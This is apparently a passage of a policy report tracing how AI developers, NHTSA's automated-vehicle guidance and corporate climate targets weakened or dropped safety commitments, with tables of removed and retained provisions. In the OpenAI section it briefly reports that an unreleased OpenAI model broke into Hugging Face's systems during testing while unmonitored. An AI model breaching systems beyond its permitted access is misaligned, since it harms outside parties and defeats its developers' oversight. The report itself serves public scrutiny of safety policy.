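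This looks much like what version 1.0 would have required, and it counts against the view that Anthropic would never accept a costly delay. But it is narrower than a pause in development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the industry should slow down but calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei describes the company's recent steps as voluntary and hopes to formalize them over time. On 2 December, Anthropic's policy page still listed version 3.4 as the newest, so the company remained free to end the delay at any time.

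### Was the promise ever binding?

Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment's primer on if-then commitments, also led the work on version 3.0. In a blog post that Williams and Freund quote, Karnofsky calls the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause the biggest change in the new policy. That is clearer than anything in Anthropic's own announcement, but an employee's post does not count as part of the company's account.

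The word "implied" has some basis in the texts, but it understates them. It fits the summary in version 2.2 reasonably well, since readers had to infer that a commitment not to train or deploy could mean a pause. In version 1.0, however, Anthropic stated the implication itself, writing that its commitment to the safety levels "implies that we commit to pause". The clause in version 2.2 on pausing training was an explicit promise.

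According to Williams and Freund, some people who had relied on the promise complained that Anthropic had presented a weak commitment as a firm one, while others argued that the commitment had been stronger than the company's defenders now suggested. The first complaint best fits the later versions, because their wider escape clause made every safeguard conditional in principle. The second fits version 1.0, where the exception was so narrow that it would hardly ever have applied.

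Williams and Freund accept that the commitment was always conditional and say they had never thought a pause likely. But they also find that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it. The introduction to version 3.0 supports this finding. It describes Anthropic's previous policy as a commitment to keep the risks from its own models acceptable, whatever its rivals did. That description omits the escape clause, which had made rivals' conduct a consideration, so it is understandable that outsiders also read the policy as unconditional.

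Anthropic broke the promise only if it carried on when the policy called for a pause. Anthropic maintains that it restructured the policy before reaching the levels where it expected trouble, and the policy had always allowed the board to approve changes. On that account, Anthropic withdrew the promise before the policy required a pause.

The difference may not matter much to those who relied on the promise, because a company can benefit from such a promise long before keeping it requires any sacrifice. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, but he does not name the pause as an example.

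Their best complaint is about October 2024, when Anthropic softened the pause and widened the escape clause but said in its changelog that the commitment was still in place. When it withdrew the general promise sixteen months later, in 2026, it at least published a new policy that openly made its strongest safeguards depend on other companies.

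## What other AI developers removed or loosened

Besides Anthropic and Google DeepMind, five developers have revised their frameworks. The counts below come from Zhu.

| Revision | Old commitments | Retained | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Dec 2023 to Apr 2025 | 41 | 9 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Meta, Feb 2025 to Apr 2026 | 49 | 25 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
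| xAI, Feb to Aug 2025 | 42 | 15 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| xAI, Aug to Dec 2025 | 43 | 39 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| xAI, Dec 2025 to Jun 2026 | 48 | 14 | 24 | 10 | 10 |
| Microsoft, Feb 2025 to Feb 2026 | 40 | 27 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Naver, Jun 2024 to Jul 2026 | 17 | 2 | 11 | 4 | 9 |

OpenAI kept fewer than a quarter of its original commitments intact, while Microsoft kept two-thirds. Naver kept the smallest share, but that figure is based on an English summary of its first framework.

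### OpenAI: from the Beta to version 2

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded each danger as low, medium, high or critical, and allowed the company to release a model only if the danger was medium or below with safeguards in place. Version 2, from April 2025, dropped the two lower grades. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases a model with High capability. The table compares several other changes with the twelve-item changelog in version 2.

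| Subject | Beta | Version 2 | Changelog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing a model for tests | Also test "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector" | Test a version that rarely refuses, and fine-tune it if, for example, OpenAI will release the weights | "Provide more detail" on methods |
| When to test | Before, during and after training, including after any doubling of effective compute | Before deployment, and during development if forecasts justify it | Nothing |
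| Models derived from one below High | No exemption | "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" | Nothing |
| Outside access | "continue to enable external research and government access" | Third-party tests "when available and feasible", if OpenAI thinks a release warrants deeper testing | Nothing |
| Audits of test results | Independent third parties will audit them | No promise of audits | Nothing |
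| Persuasion | One of four tracked dangers | Outside the framework | Stated |
| Safety drills | Recommended at least yearly | No drills | "Deprioritize safety drills" |

The first row concerns how hard OpenAI tries to bring out a model's dangerous abilities. Under the Beta, OpenAI would fine-tune a model (train it further on selected examples) for a particular misuse, such as hacking, and test it without safeguards to see the worst it could do. Version 2 instead matches the test to the access OpenAI expects an attacker to have. This is a reasonable way to save effort when people can reach a model only through a chat window, since they can't retrain it. OpenAI also lists letting customers fine-tune a model as a change that can require a new assessment. However, someone who stole the weights could retrain the model at will, and the Beta's method covered that case better.

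The exemption for derived models, which appears in a footnote, covers models that OpenAI makes by fine-tuning an existing model, distilling it (training another model to imitate it) or quantizing it (storing its numbers less precisely). The innocent explanation is convincing for quantizing, which rarely makes a model more capable, but less so for fine-tuning, because developers usually fine-tune a model to make it better at something. The exemption doesn't apply when OpenAI has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly, but testing is one of the main ways to find such a reason. It also doesn't apply to models derived from one that has crossed a High threshold, so it should matter less over time.

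OpenAI now decides case by case whether to test a model before it is ready for release, instead of using a trigger based on computing power. The change also has a practical defense. OpenAI explained in version 2 that it was releasing better models more often, and that new reasoning methods could add abilities without as much training. The old trigger would miss some of those gains, but OpenAI could have kept it and added one for reasoning methods.

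### Outside testers and persuasion

The Beta promised access for outside researchers and governments, and independent audits of OpenAI's test results. Version 2 offers third-party testing of models and safeguards, but only if OpenAI decides that a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. It still promises regular outside audits, but of security controls rather than test results. The best defense of the change is that few organizations could do this work in 2025. Even in the Beta, OpenAI's example scenarios assumed that "qualified and effective auditors can be found". That explains the new condition about availability, but not why OpenAI must first decide that testing is warranted, or why the changelog omits the change.

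OpenAI has since gone beyond the text of version 2. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, announces a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and its models' alignment. The pilot's rules cover on-site work, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. This is probably more useful to outsiders than the vague access promised in the Beta, but because it is a pilot, OpenAI could end it without breaking a promise in its framework.

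The change on persuasion was larger, and OpenAI announced it. The Beta's High level covered models as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", and its Critical level covered models that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI could release a model at either level only after safeguards had reduced the risk to medium. Version 2 removed the category. OpenAI said persuasion does not fit its definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would rely instead on its usage policies and on investigations of misuse, and argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions.

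This argument works better for the High level than for the Critical one. The harm of a manipulated election is hard to count in deaths or dollars. But the Beta had described Critical persuasion as "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states", and such a weapon could cause severe harm. thezvi cited the Critical level in objecting to the change, and argued that the need for a societal response did not let OpenAI "off the hook". thezvi added that OpenAI's own o3 model recommended reinstating persuasion as at least a research category.

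OpenAI kept some related subjects under other headings. The Beta's persuasion category included tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information). Version 2 places both among its research categories, which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds.

### What reviewers praised in version 2

This revision also brought improvements. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman found the new structure more sensible and the thinking about tests and safeguards clearer. Stein-Perlman particularly welcomed the attention to misaligned models that OpenAI uses internally, a subject the Beta had covered in one sentence. But Stein-Perlman also judged that version 2 "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI generally didn't state how confident it must be that its safeguards work.

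OpenAI also lowered one threshold for Critical cyber capability. In the Beta, one way to qualify was to find previously unknown flaws and build working attacks on them "across all software projects", which hardly any model could do, however dangerous it was. Version 2 requires this only for "many hardened real-world critical systems". The change mattered in September 2026, when OpenAI rated Astra as Critical because it could do this across many well-protected systems. That finding alone would not have been enough under the Beta, although Astra might have qualified another way.

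### Is there a version 3?

OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August 2026, described the early evidence about Astra and an incident at the AI company Hugging Face as signs of growing risks. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face's systems during testing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in response. When OpenAI rated Astra two weeks later, it still linked to the 2025 version.

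OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September that it was working on a framework to codify new training practices. The framework could be the promised rewrite or a separate document.

In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework "before reaching such a level with any model", meaning the Critical level. Because of the delay, Astra reached that level before the update. OpenAI had stated an expectation rather than made a promise, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it paused work on Astra and about two weeks of other training. It also required new monitoring for its most capable training runs, which takes roughly 20% extra computing. Still, comparing the two published versions would not reveal the missed expectation, because OpenAI has not edited the sentence.

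The breach also happened at the stage where version 2 had given OpenAI more discretion over testing. That isn't enough to blame the revision. OpenAI's chief scientist said the company had not been monitoring the model because it underestimated its abilities, and nobody has shown that testing on the Beta's schedule would have caught the problem.

### OpenAI's second framework

In May 2026, OpenAI published a newer document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework's two upper tiers for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons closely follow the High and Critical thresholds in version 2. It also covers harms on a much smaller scale, including single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

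Persuasion returns in this document as "harmful manipulation", a category that includes influence operations and election interference. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. It sets no tiers, so no level of persuasive ability blocks a release, whereas a high enough level did under the Beta.

The new document further weakens the promise of outside involvement. It says that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", whereas version 2 says that OpenAI will work with outside testers under certain conditions. The new document also does not repeat version 2's instruction to halt development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

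The older promises still stand. OpenAI (2026) said when it announced the new document that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. But OpenAI's official framework under California's law is the Frontier Governance Framework. Stelling and colleagues note that the law allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. Promises that appear only in the Preparedness Framework may therefore be harder to enforce.

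The new document improves on version 2 by including a promise from OpenAI to publish a changelog, with justifications, within 30 days of any material update. The promise covers only the Frontier Governance Framework, so it does not oblige OpenAI to itemize the changes when it finishes rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

### Meta

Meta's change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" is less drastic than those headings suggest. The passage in version 1.1 that ruled out external release at the high-risk threshold also told staff to reduce the risk to moderate levels, after which Meta could presumably have released the model.

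Version 2 makes that route explicit and adds the condition that Meta must have "strong additional evidence" that its safeguards can withstand deliberate attacks. Zhu codes the change as a mixed weakening. That seems right, because the default has moved from withholding the model to releasing it under conditions, and Meta judges whether it has met them. But a reader who saw only the two headings would probably overestimate the loss.

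The rest of the revision doesn't look like a retreat either. Meta strengthened slightly more commitments than it weakened or removed, and its 57 additions outnumber all the commitments in the old version. It clearly announced only 15 of the additions (26%), compared with 5 of the 11 commitments it weakened or removed (45%). Since it announced a larger share of the losses, Meta more likely left changes out because seven changelog items could not cover all 81 than because it wanted to hide the losses. The counts don't show how valuable the additions are, and a long list of procedures would not necessarily make up for a looser rule on release. The counts also exclude the unlabeled edit of March 2025, which had already narrowed the old framework's scope.

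### xAI

xAI has never published an account of a revision, so readers have to find every change themselves. In its first large revision, in August 2025, xAI replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards by attacking them. Zhu codes this as a weakening because it changed who must take part. A different sentence describes information that xAI "may also provide". Zhu treats that as a separate commitment about disclosure, though a hurried reader could mistake it for the replacement.

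A company might have good reasons to stop promising outside tests. Its own staff can test more often and with fuller access, and giving outsiders access to an unprotected model carries security risks. xAI could also keep using outside testers without promising to. But xAI gave no reason, so readers can't tell whether any of this applies.

In June 2026, xAI stopped requiring a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2" on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models will lie under pressure, as its condition for releasing a system. It had also planned to add thresholds based on other benchmarks. The replacement text has no numerical threshold. xAI says that it applies acceptance criteria to each risk it identifies, "incorporating a margin of security", and decides whether the risk is acceptable.

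The old threshold was poor because a model that lied in 49% of the test cases would have passed, and little can be learned about most catastrophic risks from a single benchmark. Criteria for every risk could be an improvement, and the term "systemic risk" matches the language of European regulation, which may explain the rewrite. But under the old text, any outsider with access to the model could have run MASK and shown if xAI had exceeded its limit, while the new text offers no result that outsiders can verify.

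When xAI made this revision, California law already required large developers to justify material modifications within thirty days. The requirement probably applied here, but Zhu's search found no justification, so xAI either didn't publish one or put it somewhere the search missed.

### Microsoft

Microsoft now promises to discuss improvements to its framework at least every twelve months instead of every six. Its changelog attributes this to "regulatory obligations", which is plausible because the EU's code requires companies to assess their frameworks at least every twelve months. Combining two overlapping reviews could save effort without making anyone less safe. However, the code sets a minimum, so it did not require Microsoft to meet less often. The loss is probably small, since outsiders could not see whether the six-monthly discussions took place or what came of them.

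Microsoft's revision was the most conservative of the large ones, but it removed or loosened nine provisions, and Microsoft clearly announced only one of those changes. This supports a narrow criticism of the changelog better than a broad criticism of the framework.

### Naver

In 2024, the South Korean internet company Naver set a goal of evaluating its AI systems every quarter to reduce the risk of losing control of them. It would test a system sooner if its performance had increased sixfold. The 2026 version of its safety framework omits both the quarterly schedule and the sixfold trigger. Naver now assesses a system's impact before launch and evaluates it again afterward.

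In its press release, Naver says it replaced "a single performance-based criterion" with separate criteria for context, use and impact. This is a sensible reason to drop the sixfold trigger, because the same model may be harmless in a shopping app and dangerous in a hospital. It explains the change to the quarterly schedule less clearly, because that schedule was based on the calendar, not on performance. Zhu codes the whole change as announced, but a stricter coder might have called it partially announced.

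Several companies have removed fixed numbers from their frameworks. OpenAI dropped its trigger for a doubling of effective compute, Anthropic dropped its trigger for a fourfold increase, Google DeepMind removed the doubling from its research threshold, and xAI dropped its numerical limit on dishonesty. Many of these figures were crude, and replacing a bad number with careful judgment can improve a policy. But as Stelling and colleagues point out, explicit limits on risk also help outsiders see when a policy is later weakened. A company that has replaced a number with a word such as "acceptable" can become more tolerant of risk without changing the text.

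### Pledges outside the frameworks

Companies also make promises on websites, in statements of principle and in official filings, which seldom have changelogs. In 2018, Google published AI principles with a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It removed the list in February 2025 and noted on the original post that it had updated the principles. In an accompanying essay, executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika argued that democracies should lead in AI and that like-minded companies and governments should work together on goals that include supporting national security.

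The essay gives an identifiable reason for the change, and a company can reasonably decide that helping a democracy defend itself is acceptable. Google also promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. But neither the note nor the essay mentioned that the weapons pledge had been removed, so under Zhu's rules the change would count as partially announced at best.

In a milder case, Anthropic removed a section from its transparency website in early 2025 about the voluntary safety commitments that it and other companies had made to the White House in 2023. After The Midas Project noticed the removal, Anthropic told the press that it still stood by the commitments and would add a section showing how its work matched them. Similarly, OpenAI had presented the Beta version of its Preparedness Framework as one way of meeting the same commitments, but version 2, published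 the same year, does not mention them.

In its US tax filing for 2023, OpenAI described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The filing for 2024 drops both "safely" and the phrase about financial return, and gives the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's charter has used this shorter wording since 2018, so the company may simply have brought its tax form into line with its charter. The OpenAI framework of April 2025 opens with the same mission and then commits the company to "safely developing and deploying" its models, as does the Frontier Governance Framework. Neither framework contains a substitute for the phrase about financial return, so its removal deserves at least as much attention as the removal of "safely".

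## US guidance for automated vehicles since 2016

AI developers write their own safety frameworks, but for automated vehicles, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes voluntary guidance on the safety subjects that companies should address. Each company may then publish a self-assessment explaining how it has done so. A promise can therefore disappear in two ways. NHTSA can drop a subject from the guidance, which leaves companies little reason to cover it, or a company can replace or withdraw its self-assessment while the guidance stays the same.

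### From fifteen areas to twelve

NHTSA's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016) listed 15 areas for companies to address. A year later, the agency replaced it with *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, which lists 12. The table gives one example of a change in each area.

| Area in 2016 | In 2017 | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | **Removed** | Seven principles for handling personal data dropped |
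| Ethical considerations | **Removed** | Advice on conflicts between different people's safety dropped |
| Registration and certification | **Removed** | Request to describe automated products to NHTSA dropped |
| Data recording and sharing | Kept as "data recording" | Plan for sharing data with other companies dropped |
| System safety | Kept | "Should include" a hazard analysis became "should also consider including" one |
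| Cybersecurity | Kept | Advice to prepare incident response plans added |
| Human-machine interface | Kept | "Should design" for people with disabilities became "encouraged to design" |
| Crashworthiness | Kept | Showing "due care" in protecting occupants became considering "additional countermeasures" |
| Consumer education | Kept | Advice to state explicitly what the system can't do added |
| Post-crash behavior | Kept | Advice against automated driving with damaged sensors dropped |
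| Federal, state and local laws | Kept | Plans to "comply with" laws became plans to "account for" them |
| Operational design domain (where and when the system can drive) | Kept | Plain-language summary in the owner's manual dropped |
| Object and event detection | Kept | List of 28 driving skills dropped |
| Fallback after a failure | Kept | "Should have" a documented process became "encouraged to have" one |
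| Validation methods | Kept | Combining simulation, track and road tests went from "should" to "may" |

The privacy principles had advised companies to collect only the personal data they needed, keep it no longer than necessary, and give owners choices about its use. In the ethics section, NHTSA had discussed situations in which a car can protect its occupants or other people, but not both. It wanted companies to make these choices deliberately and to develop the decision rules openly, with input from regulators and road users. NHTSA had also asked companies, under registration, to show drivers what an automated system can do, for instance on a label inside the vehicle. The 2017 guidance mentions registration only in advice to states about their own vehicle records.

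### Where privacy went

Readers could easily have missed that the 2017 guidance dropped the sections on privacy, ethics and registration. In the foreword, Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao wrote of encouraging systems that "guard against cyber-attacks and protect consumer privacy." NHTSA acknowledged only in an endnote that privacy and ethics were "also important elements for entities to deliberate", and gave a web address for its approach to each. The guidance had no such note about registration.

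At that address, readers had to click through and expand a series of questions and answers, according to *First Take*, published the day after the release by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank. NHTSA said there that the removed sections "remain important and are areas for further discussion and research". It also identified the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, as the main authority on privacy.

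NHTSA moved the subject of privacy without most of the advice, so the change only resembles relocation. The answers that the Future of Privacy Forum quotes explain why NHTSA left privacy out, but not what companies should do about it. One piece of advice stayed in the guidance, in another endnote, under which companies should strictly follow the law and their own privacy agreements when handling recorded data. That holds a company to whatever its privacy notice promises, but the 2016 principles had also described what a good notice should promise.

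NHTSA announced the removal of the three areas on its website, where most readers would not look. In the official notice of the release, *Automated Driving Systems* (2017), the agency described the 12 elements and the public comments behind them but named none of the removed areas. It referred readers to the website and the "new frequently asked questions" there. Whether NHTSA dropped the advice quietly therefore depends on whether the website counts as part of its account of the revision.

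### From a letter to a publication

NHTSA also changed what it expected companies to submit. Under the 2016 policy, a company would send the agency's chief counsel a letter for each automated system at least four months before testing a new automated feature on public roads, and another after any significant update. For each of the 15 areas, a company official would mark whether the system met the guidance, did not meet it, or fell outside it, and sign. The letters were voluntary, but NHTSA wrote that it might make them mandatory.

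The 2017 guidance no longer asks companies for a letter. They may instead publish a self-assessment, preferably before testing, but NHTSA stressed that they need not delay testing or deployment to do so. For each element, a company reports either that it considered the subject or that the subject does not apply. It can no longer report that it falls short, and a company that considered a danger but did little about it could truthfully report that it considered the subject.

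NHTSA had already obtained federal paperwork clearance, valid until August 2018, to collect information under the 2016 policy. In a later filing, it described any self-assessment sent to the agency as a "courtesy copy".

The new arrangement's one advantage is that anyone can read a self-assessment, whereas the 2016 letters would have gone to the agency. Under Zhu's rules for AI frameworks, a coder would still record the change as a weakening, flagged as mixed, because it increased public disclosure but dropped the lead time, the signature and the request for updates.

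The 2017 guidance is also narrower in scope, covering only Levels 3 to 5, where the system monitors the road. In 2016, NHTSA had planned a separate assessment for Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver watches the road.

NHTSA often replaced "should" with "are encouraged to". "Encourage" is the lowest rung on Zhu's ladder of obligation. One edit strengthened the wording, from saying that a company's design process "should" describe its backup systems to saying that it "shall". That was probably a drafting accident, because the whole document is voluntary.

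NHTSA also loosened its promise to revise the guidance. In 2016 the Department of Transportation expected to revise the policy within a year and then at "roughly annual intervals". In 2017 NHTSA said it would update the guidance "regularly" and "periodically", without giving an interval. The 2016 promise was already less firm than it looked, because NHTSA's *Fact Sheet* on the policy said the agency would "review annually and update as necessary". The same distinction between reviewing and updating later appeared in Google's AI framework.

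### Testing the agency's reasons

In its official notice, NHTSA presented the new guidance as the result of the 160 public comments it had received. Several commenters had wanted NHTSA to keep or expand its coverage of privacy, not remove it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Comments on NHTSA’s Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* commended the emphasis on privacy, and CDT (2016), a digital rights group, encouraged NHTSA to explore the subject further. These groups are not a fair sample of the commenters, who also included carmakers and technology companies. But NHTSA did not identify in the notice which comments had persuaded it to remove anything.

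On its website, NHTSA gave a more specific reason, that "privacy is not directly relevant to motor vehicle safety" and is mainly the FTC's responsibility. This is a respectable argument about jurisdiction. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that it and others, including the Government Accountability Office, had asked for a clearer division of responsibilities between the two agencies.

However, the FTC's head of consumer protection had supported NHTSA's involvement. Rich (2016), in *Comment of the Director of the Bureau of Consumer Protection*, applauded the privacy principles and explained that they could help the FTC, since once companies publish privacy policies, the FTC can act against those that misstate their practices. The FTC's authority therefore does not by itself explain why NHTSA had to stop giving privacy advice.

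NHTSA also said that the guidance now focused on subjects ready for near-term use. This implies that the other subjects might return after more discussion and research, and later editions can help show whether they did.

NHTSA cited companies' worries about proprietary information and a lack of clear safety measures as its reasons for dropping the request that companies plan to share data with one another. It planned to work first on standard crash data for the government. This explanation fits later events better, because NHTSA made crash reporting to the government mandatory in 2021. It has not restored the data-sharing request.

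### Who noticed in 2017

Two privacy organizations noticed the loss within days. The Future of Privacy Forum listed all three removed areas and noted that NHTSA had largely dropped its call for data sharing. EPIC pointed out in *NHTSA Revised Automated Vehicle Policy Lacks Privacy Safeguards, Senate Considers Draft Bill* (2017) that the earlier guidance had asked developers to minimize data collection. Neither mentioned the loss of the four-month lead time or of the option to admit that a system did not meet the guidance.

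The trucking magazine Land Line's *Highway agency revamps self-driving car guidelines* listed all 12 elements and said the new version "expands on" the 2016 policy, but did not mention that the earlier policy had 15. Mobility Engineering Technology's *U.S. Dept. of Transportation Issues New Autonomous-Vehicle Guidelines* described "a dozen" elements and predicted close scrutiny of the section on federal and state roles. *Federal Government Offers New Guidance For Self-Driving Cars With Focus On Safety*, a news report reposted by Consumer Watchdog, called the guidelines a win for the industry.

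A year earlier, Next TV's *DOT Outlines Connected Car Privacy Parameters* had focused on the new privacy area. A reporter could learn of that addition by reading one document, but had to compare two to discover the removal.

### The 2018 and 2020 editions

The department's next edition, *Automated Vehicles 3.0*, appeared in 2018. According to NHTSA, it emphasized that companies should be open about how they achieve safety. The self-assessments still followed the 12 elements of 2017.

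The 2020 edition, *Automated Vehicles 4.0*, brought privacy back as a general principle. In a copy archived by StratML, the US government commits to prioritizing "safety, security, and privacy" as it supports the technology. This commitment is much broader than advising a carmaker to delete location data it no longer needs.

Later in 2020, NHTSA (2020) asked for comments on a federal safety framework for automated driving. It proposed focusing on four functions: sensing the surroundings, recognizing what is there, planning a response and controlling the vehicle. The framework could combine voluntary and binding measures, though NHTSA thought it might be too early for performance standards. Neither privacy nor ethics has a heading in the proposal's table of contents. That is understandable in a document about driving performance, but it does little to support the suggestion that the removed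 subjects were awaiting further work.

NHTSA planned to build on the department's "three primary" guidance documents, the editions of 2017, 2018 and 2020, and left out the 2016 policy. Anyone who relied on that list would start with the 12 elements in the 2017 edition and miss the three dropped from the 2016 policy. The same baseline problem affects AI frameworks.

Something close to registration returned in 2020, when NHTSA was setting up a public website where companies and governments could share where and how often they were testing automated vehicles. The site covers some of what NHTSA might have learned from the product descriptions it requested in 2016, but not the labels for drivers.

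### What became of the self-assessments

By February 2019, twelve companies had published self-assessments, according to FenderBender's *DOT Praises Companies for Releasing AV Self-Evaluations* (2019). NHTSA gave later figures in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), a notice required by federal paperwork law to renew the agency's permission to request information. It had identified 59 developers of automated driving systems, of which 27 (46%) had published a self-assessment or pointed to a web page instead.

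As far as NHTSA knew, none of the 27 companies had updated its full self-assessment, though two had added an appendix. The agency forecast about four new self-assessments a year for the next three years and no updates, although in 2017 it had written that companies would "presumably wish to update these documents over time." Cost may be one reason companies haven't updated them, since NHTSA estimates that preparing a self-assessment takes 600 hours and about $70,600 in labor. The 2016 policy would have called for a new letter after a significant change to a vehicle's software, although nobody knows how many companies would have sent one.

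The yearly counts are hard to reconcile with the earlier record. In NHTSA's table, only two self-assessments are dated 2018 or 2019, and six are undated. Even if all six were from that period, the total would be only eight, while the February 2019 list had twelve companies. The other four must either be missing from the count or have a later date, and a later date would suggest that the company had replaced its document. NHTSA's statement that it knew of no full updates is therefore weak evidence that there were none.

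NHTSA's online index, *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment*, listed 26 companies in August 2026 and named nine others whose links it had removed as inactive. Naming them is good practice because readers can search web archives for the missing documents. But Bosch, one of the twelve companies from 2019, is on neither list. The index links to documents on the companies' own sites, so a company could replace a file at the same address without any change to the index.

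Each company mostly decides what to include in its voluntary safety self-assessment. NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment Template* gave an example for only one element, crashworthiness, and suggested summaries of tests and design practices, but set no minimum results.

When NHTSA sought to renew its request, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) wanted companies to also describe how they would publish data on crashes and on how much their vehicles drive, so that outsiders could check their safety claims. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, wanted NHTSA to make self-assessments mandatory and evaluate them. NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021) had made a similar case.

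NHTSA replied that the renewal covered only the existing request, which it had based on the 2017 guidance, so the contents would stay the same. The IIHS proposal resembles the data-sharing plan in the 2016 policy, though that plan mainly concerned sharing between companies. If NHTSA had kept the plan in 2017, the IIHS could have asked the agency to strengthen an existing element. Instead, the IIHS was asking for a new one, which NHTSA treated as outside the scope of the renewal.

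The agency has also let its promise of regular updates lapse. The industry group ITS America (2024) wrote that the technical guidance had not changed since 2018, when there were no driverless deployments. It considered much of the text still relevant but wanted additions on remote assistance and on how vehicles respond to public safety officials. NHTSA confirmed in 2025 that the guidance's components had not changed since 2017. Because the 2017 promise had no deadline, the agency did not clearly break it on any particular date.

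### The crash-reporting order

NHTSA's Standing General Order of 2021, by contrast, is mandatory. It requires certain companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and some Level 2 driver-assistance systems within a set time of learning about them. NHTSA had left Level 2 systems out of its guidance in 2017. Before the order, the agency often heard about such crashes from the news or the police, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). However, crash reports describe what went wrong but not how the company tried to prevent it.

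When NHTSA relaxed its crash-reporting order in April 2025, it had to issue a formal amendment, because companies needed to know exactly what the law now required of them. This third amendment applied from the reporting period that began on 16 June 2025. NHTSA said it had removed types of crashes that seldom led to further investigation or that the automation was unlikely to have caused, and that companies would still have to report most of the kinds of crashes they had reported before.

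A formal amendment may still come without a complete explanation. NHTSA said the change was meant to "sharpen the focus on critical safety information", much as Google DeepMind described its looser thresholds as "sharpened". The agency's website describes "some of the differences" between the second and third amendments, so even this account may be partial. But readers know that a revision took place, when it took effect and which two texts to compare.

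### The position in 2025 and 2026

NHTSA still asks for self-assessments based on the 12 elements of 2017. Its index shows that the agency is cleared to do so until 30 April 2028.

NHTSA's *ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2024) proposed a voluntary program in which the agency would evaluate and oversee automated vehicles. In April 2025, under a new administration, NHTSA announced a different framework that aimed to prioritize safety, remove regulatory barriers and enable commercial deployment. In July 2026, it summarized its work under that framework and listed five activities, which did not include the proposed program. The omission doesn't show that NHTSA has withdrawn the proposal, but readers would have to look elsewhere to learn its status.

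One of the five activities is work on binding performance requirements. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the administration wants rules on how automated vehicles behave on the road. In October, *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) described federal plans to move automated vehicles from limited deployments toward broader use.

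According to the federal rulemaking agenda published by the Office of Management and Budget, NHTSA will first seek comments on how to assess the performance of automated driving systems. It expects to eventually identify "behavioral competencies" that companies must test in objective, repeatable ways. These are the driving skills, such as merging and yielding to pedestrians, that NHTSA listed in 2016 and left out a year later.

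## Corporate climate targets that disappear

A climate target has a number and a deadline, so tracking it requires less comparison of wording than tracking an AI framework or vehicle guidance. A tracker follows the target through the company's yearly reports and checks whether the company disclosed the outcome after the deadline.

For each target, the tracker should first record the base year, the end year, the size of the cut and the emissions it covers. Scope 1 emissions come from a company's own operations, such as fuel burned in its vehicles. Scope 2 emissions come from producing the energy it buys, and scope 3 emissions come from the rest of its supply chain and the use of its products.

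It also matters whether a target is absolute, limiting total emissions, or based on intensity, limiting emissions per unit of output. According to Finnair's *Annual Report 2020*, the airline emitted 785 grams of carbon dioxide for each tonne it carried one kilometer in 2019, down from 792 grams in 2018. But it flew more, so its total emissions from jet fuel rose by about 10%. Finnair therefore moved closer to an intensity target that year, but would have moved further from an absolute one.

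### What happened to the targets for 2020

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) follows 1,041 companies with emissions targets ending in 2020. These companies emitted 2.5 billion tons of scope 1 greenhouse gases that year, about 5% of the world total. The data on their targets and progress come from their answers to CDP's yearly questionnaire.

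The sample included only targets that covered at least 80% of a company's scope 1 or scope 2 emissions and ran for more than three years from the base year. It excluded targets for scope 3 emissions, which companies control less and measure less consistently. If a company had several targets of the same type, the sample included only the one that covered the most emissions. On average, the targets covered 98% of the relevant emissions and called for a cut of about 24%.

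They then sorted the targets by each company's last answer about them:

- **Achieved:** the company reported 100% progress or marked the target as achieved.
- **Failed:** the company was still reporting on the target in 2021 and had not reached it.
- **Disappeared:** the company stopped reporting on the target before 2021 without having reached it, but kept answering CDP's questionnaire.

| Outcome | Companies | Press release about the outcome | Media coverage of the outcome |
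|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 (60.8%) | 12 | 48 |
| Failed | 88 (8.5%) | 0 | 3 |
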